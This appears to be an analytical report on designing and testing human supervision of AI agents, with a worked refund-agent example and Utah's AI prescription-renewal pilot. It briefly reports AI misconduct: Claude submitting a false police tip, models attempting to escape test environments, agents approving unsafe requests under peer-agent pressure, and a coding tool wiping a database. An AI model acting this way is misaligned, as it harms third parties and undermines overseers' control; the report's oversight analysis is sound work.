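Users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. New users let the agent run without any prompts in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions or more do so in over 40%. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5% of turns to about 9%, as summarized by jc-aiwiki.

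Anthropic interprets this as users gradually coming to trust the agent, so that they stop approving each action and intervene when they need to. That is plausible, and supervising this way might be a better use of their attention. But Anthropic also notes that some people may just be changing a default they never liked. Users who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, so they may have been more trusting from the start. And a user who turns off the prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a request and has to interrupt it instead.

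The approval rate also can't show whether the approvals were right. Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 70 and approves 93%. Someone who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but catches only about five of the bad ones. A researcher would need to know which requests were bad to tell them apart, and the logs don't record that.

A high rate of refusals wouldn't show that supervision is working either. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians would have done better by overriding the AI less. They rejected its diagnosis 104 times when it differed from their own, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of those cases. When they accepted it, they were right 96% of the time.

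This approval may not always reflect trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports had both problems). Because the study only covered cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

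### Supervision that comes too late

An approval prompt at least shows someone the action. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, so the direct harm was probably small. But according to Fortune's October coverage, it took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

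The two months include the time taken to report the incident, so Anthropic may have noticed it sooner. Even so, being able to stop an agent does little good if nobody knows it needs stopping. A physician who is "immediately available" during a contrast scan can help because a technician is there to see a reaction to the contrast and call. If no human is watching an agent, something else has to raise the alarm.

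*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic built that monitors for models trying aggressively to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The description is clear about what the monitoring should do, but outsiders usually cannot check how well it works.

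METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, got a closer look than most. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR reviewed that claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm rather than because of the safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

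METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The same gap between required and delivered supervision makes medical billing records hard to interpret, but here an outsider could see some of what the public record left out. Even the public discussion includes a lapse, as Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

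The review doesn't include the share of agent activity that went unmonitored, and readers can't check the withheld examples. METR had also reviewed the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's report. In that earlier review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case that a different risk was very low. In both reviews, METR objected mostly to the quality of the evidence and did not claim that the risk was high.

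### When review is worth the time

The strongest argument for human review is that reviewers do much better when they have good information and fewer decisions to make. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and sending people the high-impact, irreversible or unusual ones. Hossain's results allow a rough estimate of what this could save.

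Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe. In the last row of the table, an automatic filter picks out 100 requests for review, including 9 of the unsafe ones. Catching 9 out of 10 is a reasonable assumption, since the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89% of violations in their tests, but the figure of 100 is invented. The other numbers are calculated from the volunteers' error rates and median times.

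| What people review | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, ordinary prompt | 4.5 | 82 | 4.5 hours |
| All 1,000, best display | 7.6 | 140 | 9.2 hours |
| 100 selected, best display | 6.8 | 13 | 55 minutes |

Selective review stops nearly as many unsafe requests as checking every request with the same display, and takes a tenth of the time. It also stops more unsafe requests than the ordinary prompt, with far fewer needless refusals.

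All three rows are probably too optimistic, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this pattern among people labeling items. In one of its experiments, they missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. As an agent becomes more reliable, its errors become rarer, so its supervisor may become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

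Dissanayake's study suggests that attention may fade quickly. When people had just seen the agent visibly fail, they caught the hidden defect in the next task 12 times out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught it 1 time out of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so the result is worth following up but isn't a reliable estimate. One person interviewed beforehand described this happening in their own work: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

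None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether careful review turns into routine approval. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes and Hossain's about 20. The evidence for a long-term decline comes from interviews, the labeling research and logs that have other explanations. There are also signs that people can improve. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may explain some of that improvement. If the feedback also helped, most people approving an agent's actions at work would not get that benefit, because they never find out which approvals were mistakes.

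Which answers people review also depends on the filter and on how well the system signals which ones need checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organization that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up reviewing about a third more work.

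Automatic reviewers can also disagree with people about what counts as an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written clinical notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have been too strict. In another study, changing the criterion an automated reviewer used lowered the error rate it found in the same 100 notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. If an automated reviewer decides which outputs people check, a strict criterion could give them too many false alarms, while a looser one could let through the errors they were meant to catch.

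## How to write supervision levels for agents that can be checked

A company can truthfully report that a person supervises its AI agent even if that person would miss most of the agent's mistakes. Most current scales allow this because they name the supervisor's role but don't set a standard for how well the supervisor performs it. If a level listed specific duties, an outsider with access to the records could check whether the supervision took place.

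### A refund agent with three labels

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. On a typical day it grants 1,000 refunds and refuses another 200 requests. Of the refunds, 700 are for $50 or less, 250 are for more than $50 and up to $200, and 50 are larger. The shop's first attempt at supervision levels reads:

1. Close supervision: a person approves every refund.
2. Available supervision: a person is available while the agent works.
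3. General oversight: a person oversees the agent's performance.

The shop could meet all three while barely supervising the agent. At level 1, one employee could approve 1,000 refunds in an eight-hour shift, or one every 29 seconds without breaks. Volunteers in Hossain's experiment took a median of 33 seconds with the best display and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. At level 2, the available person could spend the day in meetings, because nothing would alert them to a mistake. At level 3, a manager could glance at a monthly chart of total refunds.

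Longer rules can fail in the same way if a key term is vague. Medical direction requires an anesthesiologist to take part in the patient's emergence from anesthesia, but Medicare never defined when emergence ends. John Donegan, a nurse anesthetist, sued a Kansas City practice, alleging that its anesthesiologists were not in the operating room during emergence. The practice counted visits in the recovery room as taking part. According to *Donegan v. Anesthesia Associates of Kansas City, PC*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, the practice's chair of anesthesia at one hospital testified that in 70% of the cases where she certified her presence at emergence, she first saw the patient after they had left the operating room.

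The court ruled for the practice because it found the practice's reading of the rule reasonable, and an appeals court agreed that Medicare had left an obvious ambiguity unresolved for decades, according to Justia's summary of *Donegan v. Anesthesia Assoc* (2016). The case was about billing and doesn't show whether any patient was harmed.

### Duties someone can check

Epstein and Dexter needed a definition of emergence from anesthesia that a computer could apply to operating room records, so they counted it as the three minutes after removal of the breathing tube. A supervision level should define just as exactly which actions need approval. Safin and Balta distinguish a fixed checkpoint, where the agent always stops, from escalation, where the agent decides when to ask. Requiring approval for "refunds over $50" creates a checkpoint, but requiring it for "unusual refunds" leaves the decision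 to the agent, which may not notice that a refund is unusual.

The Donegan case is good evidence that a vague trigger is hard to enforce. Yan's experiment is moderate evidence that approval gates stop some errors. People who had to approve every action blocked most of those that overreached, but the experiment was short and the stakes were low.

The reviewer's competence needs a test too. The Inspector General's audit found unqualified staff doing delegated work, and advanced programmers in Dissanayake's experiment fixed far more hidden defects than beginners did. Both findings are only suggestive, because the audit didn't measure harm and the coding comparison involved 13 people. For refunds, planting faults, as Ghanem proposes, would test reviewers better than requiring a credential, since an experienced shop clerk might catch more of them than a software engineer.

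The clinical evidence is strongest for limiting supervisor load. Burns and colleagues found 15% higher odds of death or major complications at the highest loads they compared. The increase is modest, and because the study was observational, unrecorded differences between patients could explain some or all of it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies in which people oversaw multiple agents, vehicles or robots less well under time pressure or in cluttered conditions.

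This supports having a limit but not any particular number, because the right number depends on the tools. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a new interface let 16 people run about one more coding agent at a time and finish an average of 5.7 of six tasks instead of 4.2. Before raising its limit, a company should check whether people also catch more errors, since they could finish more work without doing so.

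A limit based on the average day would also be too loose at busy times. Epstein and Dexter calculated that with one anesthesiologist for every three rooms, there would be too few anesthesiologists at some point on 99% of days, or on 14% if staff breaks and everything up to 8 a.m. were left out. A shop would have a similar busy period in the week after a big sale, so its limit should apply to each hour. Other duties also count as load. The medical direction rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Conditions for payment*, bars the physician from performing other services that would interfere with the seven steps.

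It's harder to say how quickly a supervisor should respond. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2012) considers it impossible to set one time or distance for "immediately available", because hospitals differ in size and layout. But it wants each department to write its own objective limits, such as a time or a map. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center keeps the directing anesthesiologist within a defined area and defines being "occupied", which includes doing anything that would be dangerous to leave immediately. Companies could likewise choose their own response time and then prove that they meet it.

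The evidence for any specific response time is weak. In Kerlin's trial, patients did no measurably better with an intensivist on the unit than with one on the phone, which is a reason not to insist that supervisors watch agents as they work. But those patients had residents nearby who could call for help. A response time is useless unless something alerts the supervisor, as the two months it took to detect and report Claude's false police tip suggest.

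Finally, the level should specify what to record. Incident-to billing hides who treated the patient in roughly 40% of nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' visits. By contrast, the logs in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* let researchers trace who introduced, caught and fixed each corrected error. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants, human or AI, so a log with only the final approver's name would have left out much of what happened. This is strong evidence that outsiders can't check supervision without good records, though it doesn't show that keeping records makes the work safer.

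### The three levels as duties

The table rewrites the shop's levels. The numbers are only illustrative, and a real shop would adjust them to its own data.

| Duty | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds that wait for a person's approval | All | Over $50, or to a new card or account | Over $200, or to a new card or account |
| Reviewer's competence | Catches at least 24 of 30 planted bad refunds, every three months | Same | Same |
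| Maximum load | 40 decisions an hour per reviewer | Same | Same |
| Checks after the decision | 10% of refusals | 10% of refusals and of refunds nobody approved | Same as level 2 |
| Maximum time to respond to an alarm | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Automatic stop | None | After $3,000 of unapproved refunds in an hour | After $6,000 of unapproved refunds in an hour |
| Power to stop | Any reviewer can freeze every copy within a minute; monthly drill | Same | Same |
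| Power to undo | Reviewer can cancel a refund until payment | Same, plus a 24-hour hold on unapproved refunds | Same as level 2 |
| Record | Agent version, level in force, evidence shown, who or what approved, and when | Same | Same |

At 40 decisions an hour, 1,000 refunds take 25 hours to review, so a shop with one reviewer could no longer claim level 1. At level 2, the log would show whether the available person had answered each alarm in time. The later checks include refusals because requiring approval for payments doesn't help a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses.

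If nobody answers an approval request, the refund has to wait. Abouleish and Stead made a similar point in a letter replying to Epstein and Dexter, saying that when every anesthesiologist is busy, a hospital may delay the next case until one is free. If the shop's system instead treated ten minutes of silence as approval, level 1 would stop working on the busiest days.

The 24-hour hold works only if someone checks the refunds in time. If the reviewers go home on Friday evening, Friday night's refunds will go out unchecked on Saturday night. The shop would have to staff the weekend or extend the hold through Monday.

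### Preventing errors and rescuing a task

An approval gate can prevent a bad refund, but it can't fix one that has already gone through. Weak evidence from medicine suggests that preventing problems and handling them afterward are separate skills. Silber's study linked direction by an anesthesiologist to fewer deaths after complications, but not to fewer complications.

According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. A company that counted only errors could therefore think its supervision was improving while its ability to handle a serious failure declined. These findings come mostly from older kinds of automation, so they are moderate evidence about AI agents.

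This is why the rescue duties in the table get stricter as approvals become rarer. At level 3, the agent pays most refunds without anyone checking first, so the shop has to respond faster when something goes wrong.

A person can rescue a task only if

time to notice + time to respond + time to stop < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose word spreads online that the agent will refund $50 to anyone who claims their parcel arrived empty, and claims start coming in at 2,000 an hour. The agent would approve $100,000 in refunds an hour. At level 2, if a supervisor took the full 30 minutes to respond, the agent would already have approved $50,000. The automatic stop would halt the agent at $3,000, in under two minutes, and the hold would let the shop cancel those refunds too. Ghanem describes a real case with a similar lesson, where an AI coding tool from Replit wiped a database. The tool couldn't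 reverse the deletion, but the platform had kept a snapshot.

Rescue also includes telling the user about the error and getting their explicit agreement before correcting it. In *SecondChance* (2026), which measures how well agents recover from errors in simulated customer-service conversations, reviewers check for this as well as whether the wrong entries are back at their correct values. If the refund agent pays a customer twice and then takes $80 back from their card without telling them, the shop's accounts will be right, but the customer may reasonably be angry.

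### One version doing one kind of task

A single level for the whole refund agent would be too crude, because the agent might reliably handle claims for damaged goods when the customer sends a photo but struggle with disputes about subscriptions. The shop could put damage claims with photos at level 3 and subscription disputes at level 1.

In medicine, risk depends heavily on the task. For example, death rates were far lower in the study of eight common operations than in Silber's. AI models can also behave very differently from one task to another. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested whether models would approve an unsafe request that other agents supported. When eight agents supported the request, Claude Opus 5.5 approved it in 39 of 81 runs of a software task but only 1 of 36 runs of a hospital task. GPT-6 Astra never approved it in the software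 task. A good record with one task or model doesn't guarantee safety with another. This is the best-supported lesson about AI, although the evidence comes from artificial scenarios.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends giving clinical AI more authority only as evidence accumulates and only for clearly defined uses. Ghanem would also repeat the measurements whenever the model changes. The shop should treat a new prompt, tool or refund policy as a change too, because any of them can alter what the agent does. After a change, each task would go back to level 1 until the new version had passed the same tests. Agents that work as a team need to be tested together, because Zheng and colleagues found that a combined system could do things its individual agents couldn't.

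That would be impractical if the supplier could update the model without notice, so the shop's contract would need to let it stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one.

### How agents differ from clinicians

Vedadi and colleagues point out that clinical supervision varies widely in practice, so there is no single model to copy. They also note that supervision is partly meant to teach trainees, a benefit that closer supervision of an agent doesn't automatically have. A resident who has to redo a plan may write a better one next time, but correcting a refund agent won't necessarily change its behavior unless someone uses the corrections to improve it.

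A supervisor can assume a lot about what a nurse anesthetist knows, because nurse anesthetists are licensed and share years of training, but can't assume the same about an agent. The clinical evidence that loose supervision causes no large harm in routine surgery is therefore almost irrelevant to agents. Agents still need a competent reviewer and a limit on that reviewer's workload. The alarm becomes more important, because an anesthetist usually knows when to call for help, but an agent may not realize that it has made a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is only useful if they "can independently see into the loop", which an agent's own summary of its work doesn't allow.

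Copies of an agent can also repeat one mistake thousands of times. Two anesthetists working in different rooms will probably make different mistakes, but the shop's copies would probably all fall for the same story about an empty parcel. The load limit is still useful, but a reviewer who misses the problem once may miss it every time. Someone must therefore have the power to stop every copy. Once someone finds the fault, though, one fix can correct them all.

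Adding more AI reviewers only partly solves this. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have produced. Agents can also sway each other: in the software task above, Opus approved the unsafe request in 18 of 81 runs when one other agent supported it, and more than twice as often when eight did. Approval by several agents shouldn't count as several independent checks.

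Clinicians can earn looser supervision through experience, and their skills rarely change overnight. An agent can earn it too, but an update from its developer can change its skills overnight, so each new version has to earn looser supervision again.

The comparison with medicine is weakest on speed. An "immediately available" supervisor is useful in a hospital because many emergencies allow at least a minute or two for help to arrive, but an agent can finish before anyone reads the alert. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, and that it may be impossible to oversee consequential, irreversible actions effectively. For those actions, having a human available can't replace prior approval or an automatic limit. Approval gates may still suit many agents better than they would suit anesthesia, because most refunds, for example,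 can wait an hour and a patient under anesthesia can't.

The lesson about keeping records is much easier to follow with agents than in medicine, because software can log everything an agent does and cheaply rerun the agent on old cases. The shop could replay last month's requests overnight before moving a new version to level 2. But a complete log of the agent's actions doesn't show whether the reviewer was paying attention.

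### Box-ticking, cost and simple labels

Detailed duties can turn into box-ticking. The Kansas City practice could bill a case at the medical direction rate once an anesthesiologist had initialed four lines on a form. The University of California paid $1.2 million to settle a suit alleging that anesthesiologists at UC Irvine filled out patient records before procedures had started, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC to pay $1.2 million to settle suit targeting UCI Medical Center* (2013). The settlement doesn't establish that the allegation was true, but there was an incentive to complete the paperwork whether or not the duties had been done.

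The best defense against gaming is to rely less on what supervisors write about themselves. The shop's software can record when a reviewer opened the evidence and when they decided, and planted bad refunds can show whether reviewers catch errors. This won't stop all gaming, since reviewers may learn to recognize the planted cases, so Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and changing them regularly. Vague labels don't avoid the problem either, because they give nobody a way to notice when review has become reflexive, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns can happen long before a visible failure.

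Fixed numbers can also be unreasonable for some organizations. An accreditation official quoted in Relias Media's *SDS Accreditation Update* gave this as the reason for leaving "immediately available" without a time limit and letting surveyors use their judgment. That is fair when one rule has to cover every facility, but it isn't a reason for an individual facility or shop to avoid setting its own limit.

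The cost objection is stronger. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the point of using an agent. Level 1, for example, takes 25.5 hours of review a day, including the later checks, compared with 9.75 hours for level 2 and about 4 for level 3.

Level 1 may not be worth it for small refunds. Suppose 2% of the 700 refunds of $50 or less are mistakes, with an average value of $30. Those mistakes cost the shop 14 × $30 = $420 a day. Approving all 700 beforehand, instead of checking 70 afterward, takes another 15.75 hours a day, or about $470 at $30 an hour, so even a perfect reviewer would cost more than they saved. Reviewing the 50 largest refunds takes 75 minutes and costs $37.50 a day, so catching one mistake a week would pay for it.

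This calculation counts only the shop's money, so it would be a poor guide for an agent whose mistakes mainly hurt other people. The company would have too little reason to pay for review. If a company can't afford the supervision such an agent needs, it should limit what the agent can do, perhaps by having it draft decisions for staff to carry out.

Simple labels are useful, though. Zheng and colleagues argue that reviewers will apply an overly complex scheme inconsistently or ignore it, and they have found that nicknames such as "eyes on" help people discuss their levels. Customers won't read a table of nine duties either. But a short label can describe a duty, such as "A person approves every refund over $50." It should also link to the full rules and give their date, because rules can change while the label stays the same. Medicare kept the name "direct supervision" when it let physicians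 supervise by video instead of being in the building.

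## How to test whether a supervision level makes agents safer

An online shop could carry out every duty in its supervision levels and still prevent very little harm. Its reviewers might pass their tests and keep within their load limit, yet mostly catch bad refunds that the payment company would have blocked anyway. A test of a supervision level therefore has to answer three questions, in this order:

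1. Did supervisors deliver the supervision that the level requires?
2. Did their work change what happened to the agent's errors?
3. Did harm fall by enough to justify the cost?

The order matters because a disappointing final result is hard to interpret without the earlier answers. The opt-out studies had this problem because the opt-outs had barely changed who gave the anesthetic. If a company adds an approval step and harm stays the same, the step may be useless, or the reviewers may have approved actions without checking them.

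### Where errors get through

A simple model shows where supervision can fail:

uncaught errors = e × (1 − r × c × u)

Here e is the share of tasks in which the agent makes an error, r is the share of those errors that reach a reviewer, c is the share of reviewed errors that the reviewer recognizes, and u is the share of recognized errors that someone stops in time. The table compares three arrangements for an agent with an error rate of 1% (e = 0.01), assuming that people stop every error they recognize in time (u = 1). All the inputs are illustrative.

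| Arrangement | r | c | Uncaught errors | Per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything inattentively | 1 | 0.3 | 0.70% | 700 |
| A person carefully reviews a random fifth | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.82% | 820 |
| A person reviews risky actions, which contain 80% of the errors | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.44% | 440 |

Approving every action leaves far more errors here than reviewing only the risky ones, even though it sounds like the strictest arrangement. Reviewing a random fifth of actions does worst, even with the best reviewers, because four out of five errors never reach them. A small random sample is still worth keeping, since reviewers who see only risky actions learn nothing about errors elsewhere. Random sampling is the only one of the three arrangements that gives a fair estimate of how often the agent goes wrong.

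Because r, c and u multiply, a low value for one limits the benefit of raising the others. If people stop only half of the errors they recognize in the risky actions, uncaught errors rise from 0.44% to 0.72%. Training reviewers to recognize 90% of errors instead of 70% would lower the rate only to 0.64%, so the company should fix the delay first.

The model doesn't account for reviewers making correct work wrong, as physicians did with some of g-AMIE's diagnoses. If an inattentive person reviewed everything and made 0.5% of the correct tasks wrong, the final error rate would rise to about 1.2%, which is worse than with no reviewer. The model also counts every error equally and treats c as fixed, although c probably falls as reviewers take on more work.

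### Testing the supervisors

An audit can establish whether supervisors did what the level requires. The auditor checks the logs to see whether actions that needed approval waited for it, whether the reviewer opened the evidence, and how long each alarm went unanswered. An unannounced drill measures response time better, because the auditor triggers an alarm and times how long the agent keeps running. To estimate r, the auditor also needs to examine a random sample of the tasks that nobody reviewed.

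Checking whether reviewers pay attention requires a separate test with planted errors. The refund shop's pass mark is 24 out of 30, or 80%, but a test of this length is a fairly rough measure of one reviewer. A reviewer who scores exactly 24 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 61% to 92%. Someone who catches 70% of errors in the long run would pass about one time in six, while someone who catches 80% would fail about 39% of the time. The shop can use the test to find very poor reviewers, but for a good estimate of c it should pool results across reviewers. Ten reviewers with 30 planted errors each would give an average accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

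Planted errors only cover faults that somebody thought of. If testers plant too many, reviewers may become more alert than usual. The planted errors must also be harmless, so the shop's software would have to block a planted refund even if the reviewer approved it.

### Comparing two levels

To find out whether a supervision level reduces harm, a company can randomly assign each task to one of two levels. This is much easier with software than with surgical patients, and it prevents the hardest tasks from going mostly to the level with closer supervision. The company should randomize only tasks for which either level would be acceptable.

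A fair comparison needs someone to examine the final results of equally large random samples from both supervision levels, without knowing which level each result came from. The company can't just count the errors in its records, because reviewers at the closer level look harder and will record more errors even if fewer get through.

The two levels can also affect each other. If half of the tasks move to a looser level, reviewers have more time for the other half and may review those tasks unusually well. They might do much worse if they had to supervise every task at the closer level.

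A staggered rollout moves whole teams to the new level one at a time, in random order. Researchers compare each team with its own earlier results and with teams that haven't moved yet. The comparison shows how people cope when their whole team works under the new rules. But more teams are at the new level as time passes, so if an improved model is released halfway through, its effect could easily be mistaken for a benefit of supervision. It's best to keep the same model version throughout. With only five or six teams, one unusual team can also dominate the result.

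### How many tasks a trial needs

The size of a trial depends heavily on how rare the harm is. For harm rates p₁ and p₂ at the two levels, the approximate number of tasks needed at each level is

n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p₁ − p₂)²

As before, the constants give an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level. The last column is for an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day, split evenly between the levels.

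| Fall in harm | Tasks at each level | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 9 days |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 3 months |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 470,000 | 2.6 years |

When a harm is ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many tasks to detect that a supervision level halves it. Small differences also take many tasks to detect. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.70% under inattentive approval from 0.82% under careful spot checks would take about 82,000 tasks at each level. But a few dozen planted errors would be enough to show that one set of reviewers catches 30% of errors and another catches 90%. Companies should therefore test their reviewers before starting a large trial, although catching more errors doesn't guarantee less harm.

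These figures assume that the tasks are independent, and tasks that share a reviewer are not. If one reviewer is careless, errors will get through in many of that person's tasks. When each reviewer works at only one level, the trial needs more tasks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of tasks per reviewer and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results of one reviewer's tasks are. With 200 tasks per reviewer and an ICC of only 0.01, the factor is about 3. The smallest trial in the table would then need about 14,000 tasks and 70 reviewers at each level. Having every reviewer work at both levels in random order, as the attending physicians did in Finn's trial, avoids most of this increase.

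Model versions cause the same problem, and more tasks don't solve it. A trial of 100,000 tasks with one version provides a lot of information about that version, but it doesn't show whether the results hold for others.

### When a trial finds no difference

A company that wants to loosen supervision will hope to find no difference in harm, and a small trial is likely to find none even if one exists. Suppose a trial runs 2,000 tasks at each supervision level and finds 10 cases of harm at each, or 0.5%. The looser level could still plausibly raise the harm rate by 0.44 percentage points, nearly doubling it. The HandiCAP trial of anesthesia handovers had a similar limitation.

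The company should decide before the trial how much extra harm it would accept, and loosen supervision only if the results rule out anything worse. One way to set this margin is to find the point where the extra harm costs as much as the saved review time:

margin = review cost saved per task / average cost of one harm

If the looser level saves $0.50 a task and a harm costs $200 on average, the margin (the largest increase in the harm rate that the savings would offset) is 0.25 percentage points. If the true harm rate is 0.5% at both levels, a trial would need about 12,500 tasks at each level to rule out an increase that large. With a margin of 0.1 points, it would need about 78,000 at each level.

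Setting the margin first matters because someone who has seen the results can pick a margin that those results meet. If the harm falls mainly on patients or customers, the company shouldn't set the margin alone.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has rules for gradually loosening the supervision of an AI agent. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state is letting an agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law technically don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it didn't plan to intervene.

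The agent asks the patient about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must send complicated cases to a physician.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, physicians would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after it went to the pharmacy. After that, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

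The state has since tightened the first step. Doctronic now needs 250 filled prescriptions within a group of medications before that group can move to the next step, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the office still has to approve the change. This is a clear improvement, because under the old rule 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure drugs could have loosened supervision for antidepressants too. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

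The same page describes stricter rules for the state's newer "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI system can diagnose a condition and recommend treatment.

| | Doctronic's renewals | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | A physician reviews each renewal beforehand | Two independent physicians review each prescription beforehand |
| Needed to move on | 250 prescriptions per medication group, and state approval | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases |
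| Phase 2 | Physicians review every renewal afterward, for 1,000 patients | Physicians review prescriptions afterward, every week |
| Phase 3 | Physicians check 5–10% a month | Physicians check at least 10% a month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should make the system refuse or call a clinician. Doctronic's agreement also lists benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks for them.

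Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months. It describes phase 2 as a check of only 10% of cases, much looser than the terms of the agreement. The first term ran until October 2026, and the state's FAQ lists no extension.

### What the early results show

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

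The state also reported that at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases. That figure is biased upward because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also checked the approved renewals, they would probably have objected to some. It would be fairer to have two physicians independently review the same random sample.

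The second physicians sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases they saw, so one physician's judgment is not a very reliable standard. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but physicians who approve renewals without much thought would also agree with the AI. The pilot could measure how often this happens by planting faulty recommendations in the review queue, such as renewing a drug for a patient who has just started another drug that interacts with it.

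It matters how carefully physicians review decisions because the state relies on their review. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and called for the pilot's suspension. The state refused, arguing that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Reviewing every decision makes r equal to 1, but it doesn't show what c is.

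The state had some better evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update published about three months in, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic scored its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk, and none rated above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet and called for more time before drawing firm conclusions.

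The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI causes more or less harm than ordinary renewal. Patients whose renewals take too long may run out of medicine, so an AI that makes occasional mistakes could still leave them better off. The state could randomly assign suitable requests to ordinary renewal or the AI. Later, it could compare having physicians review renewals before they go out with having them review afterward.

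### What 250 clean renewals can rule out

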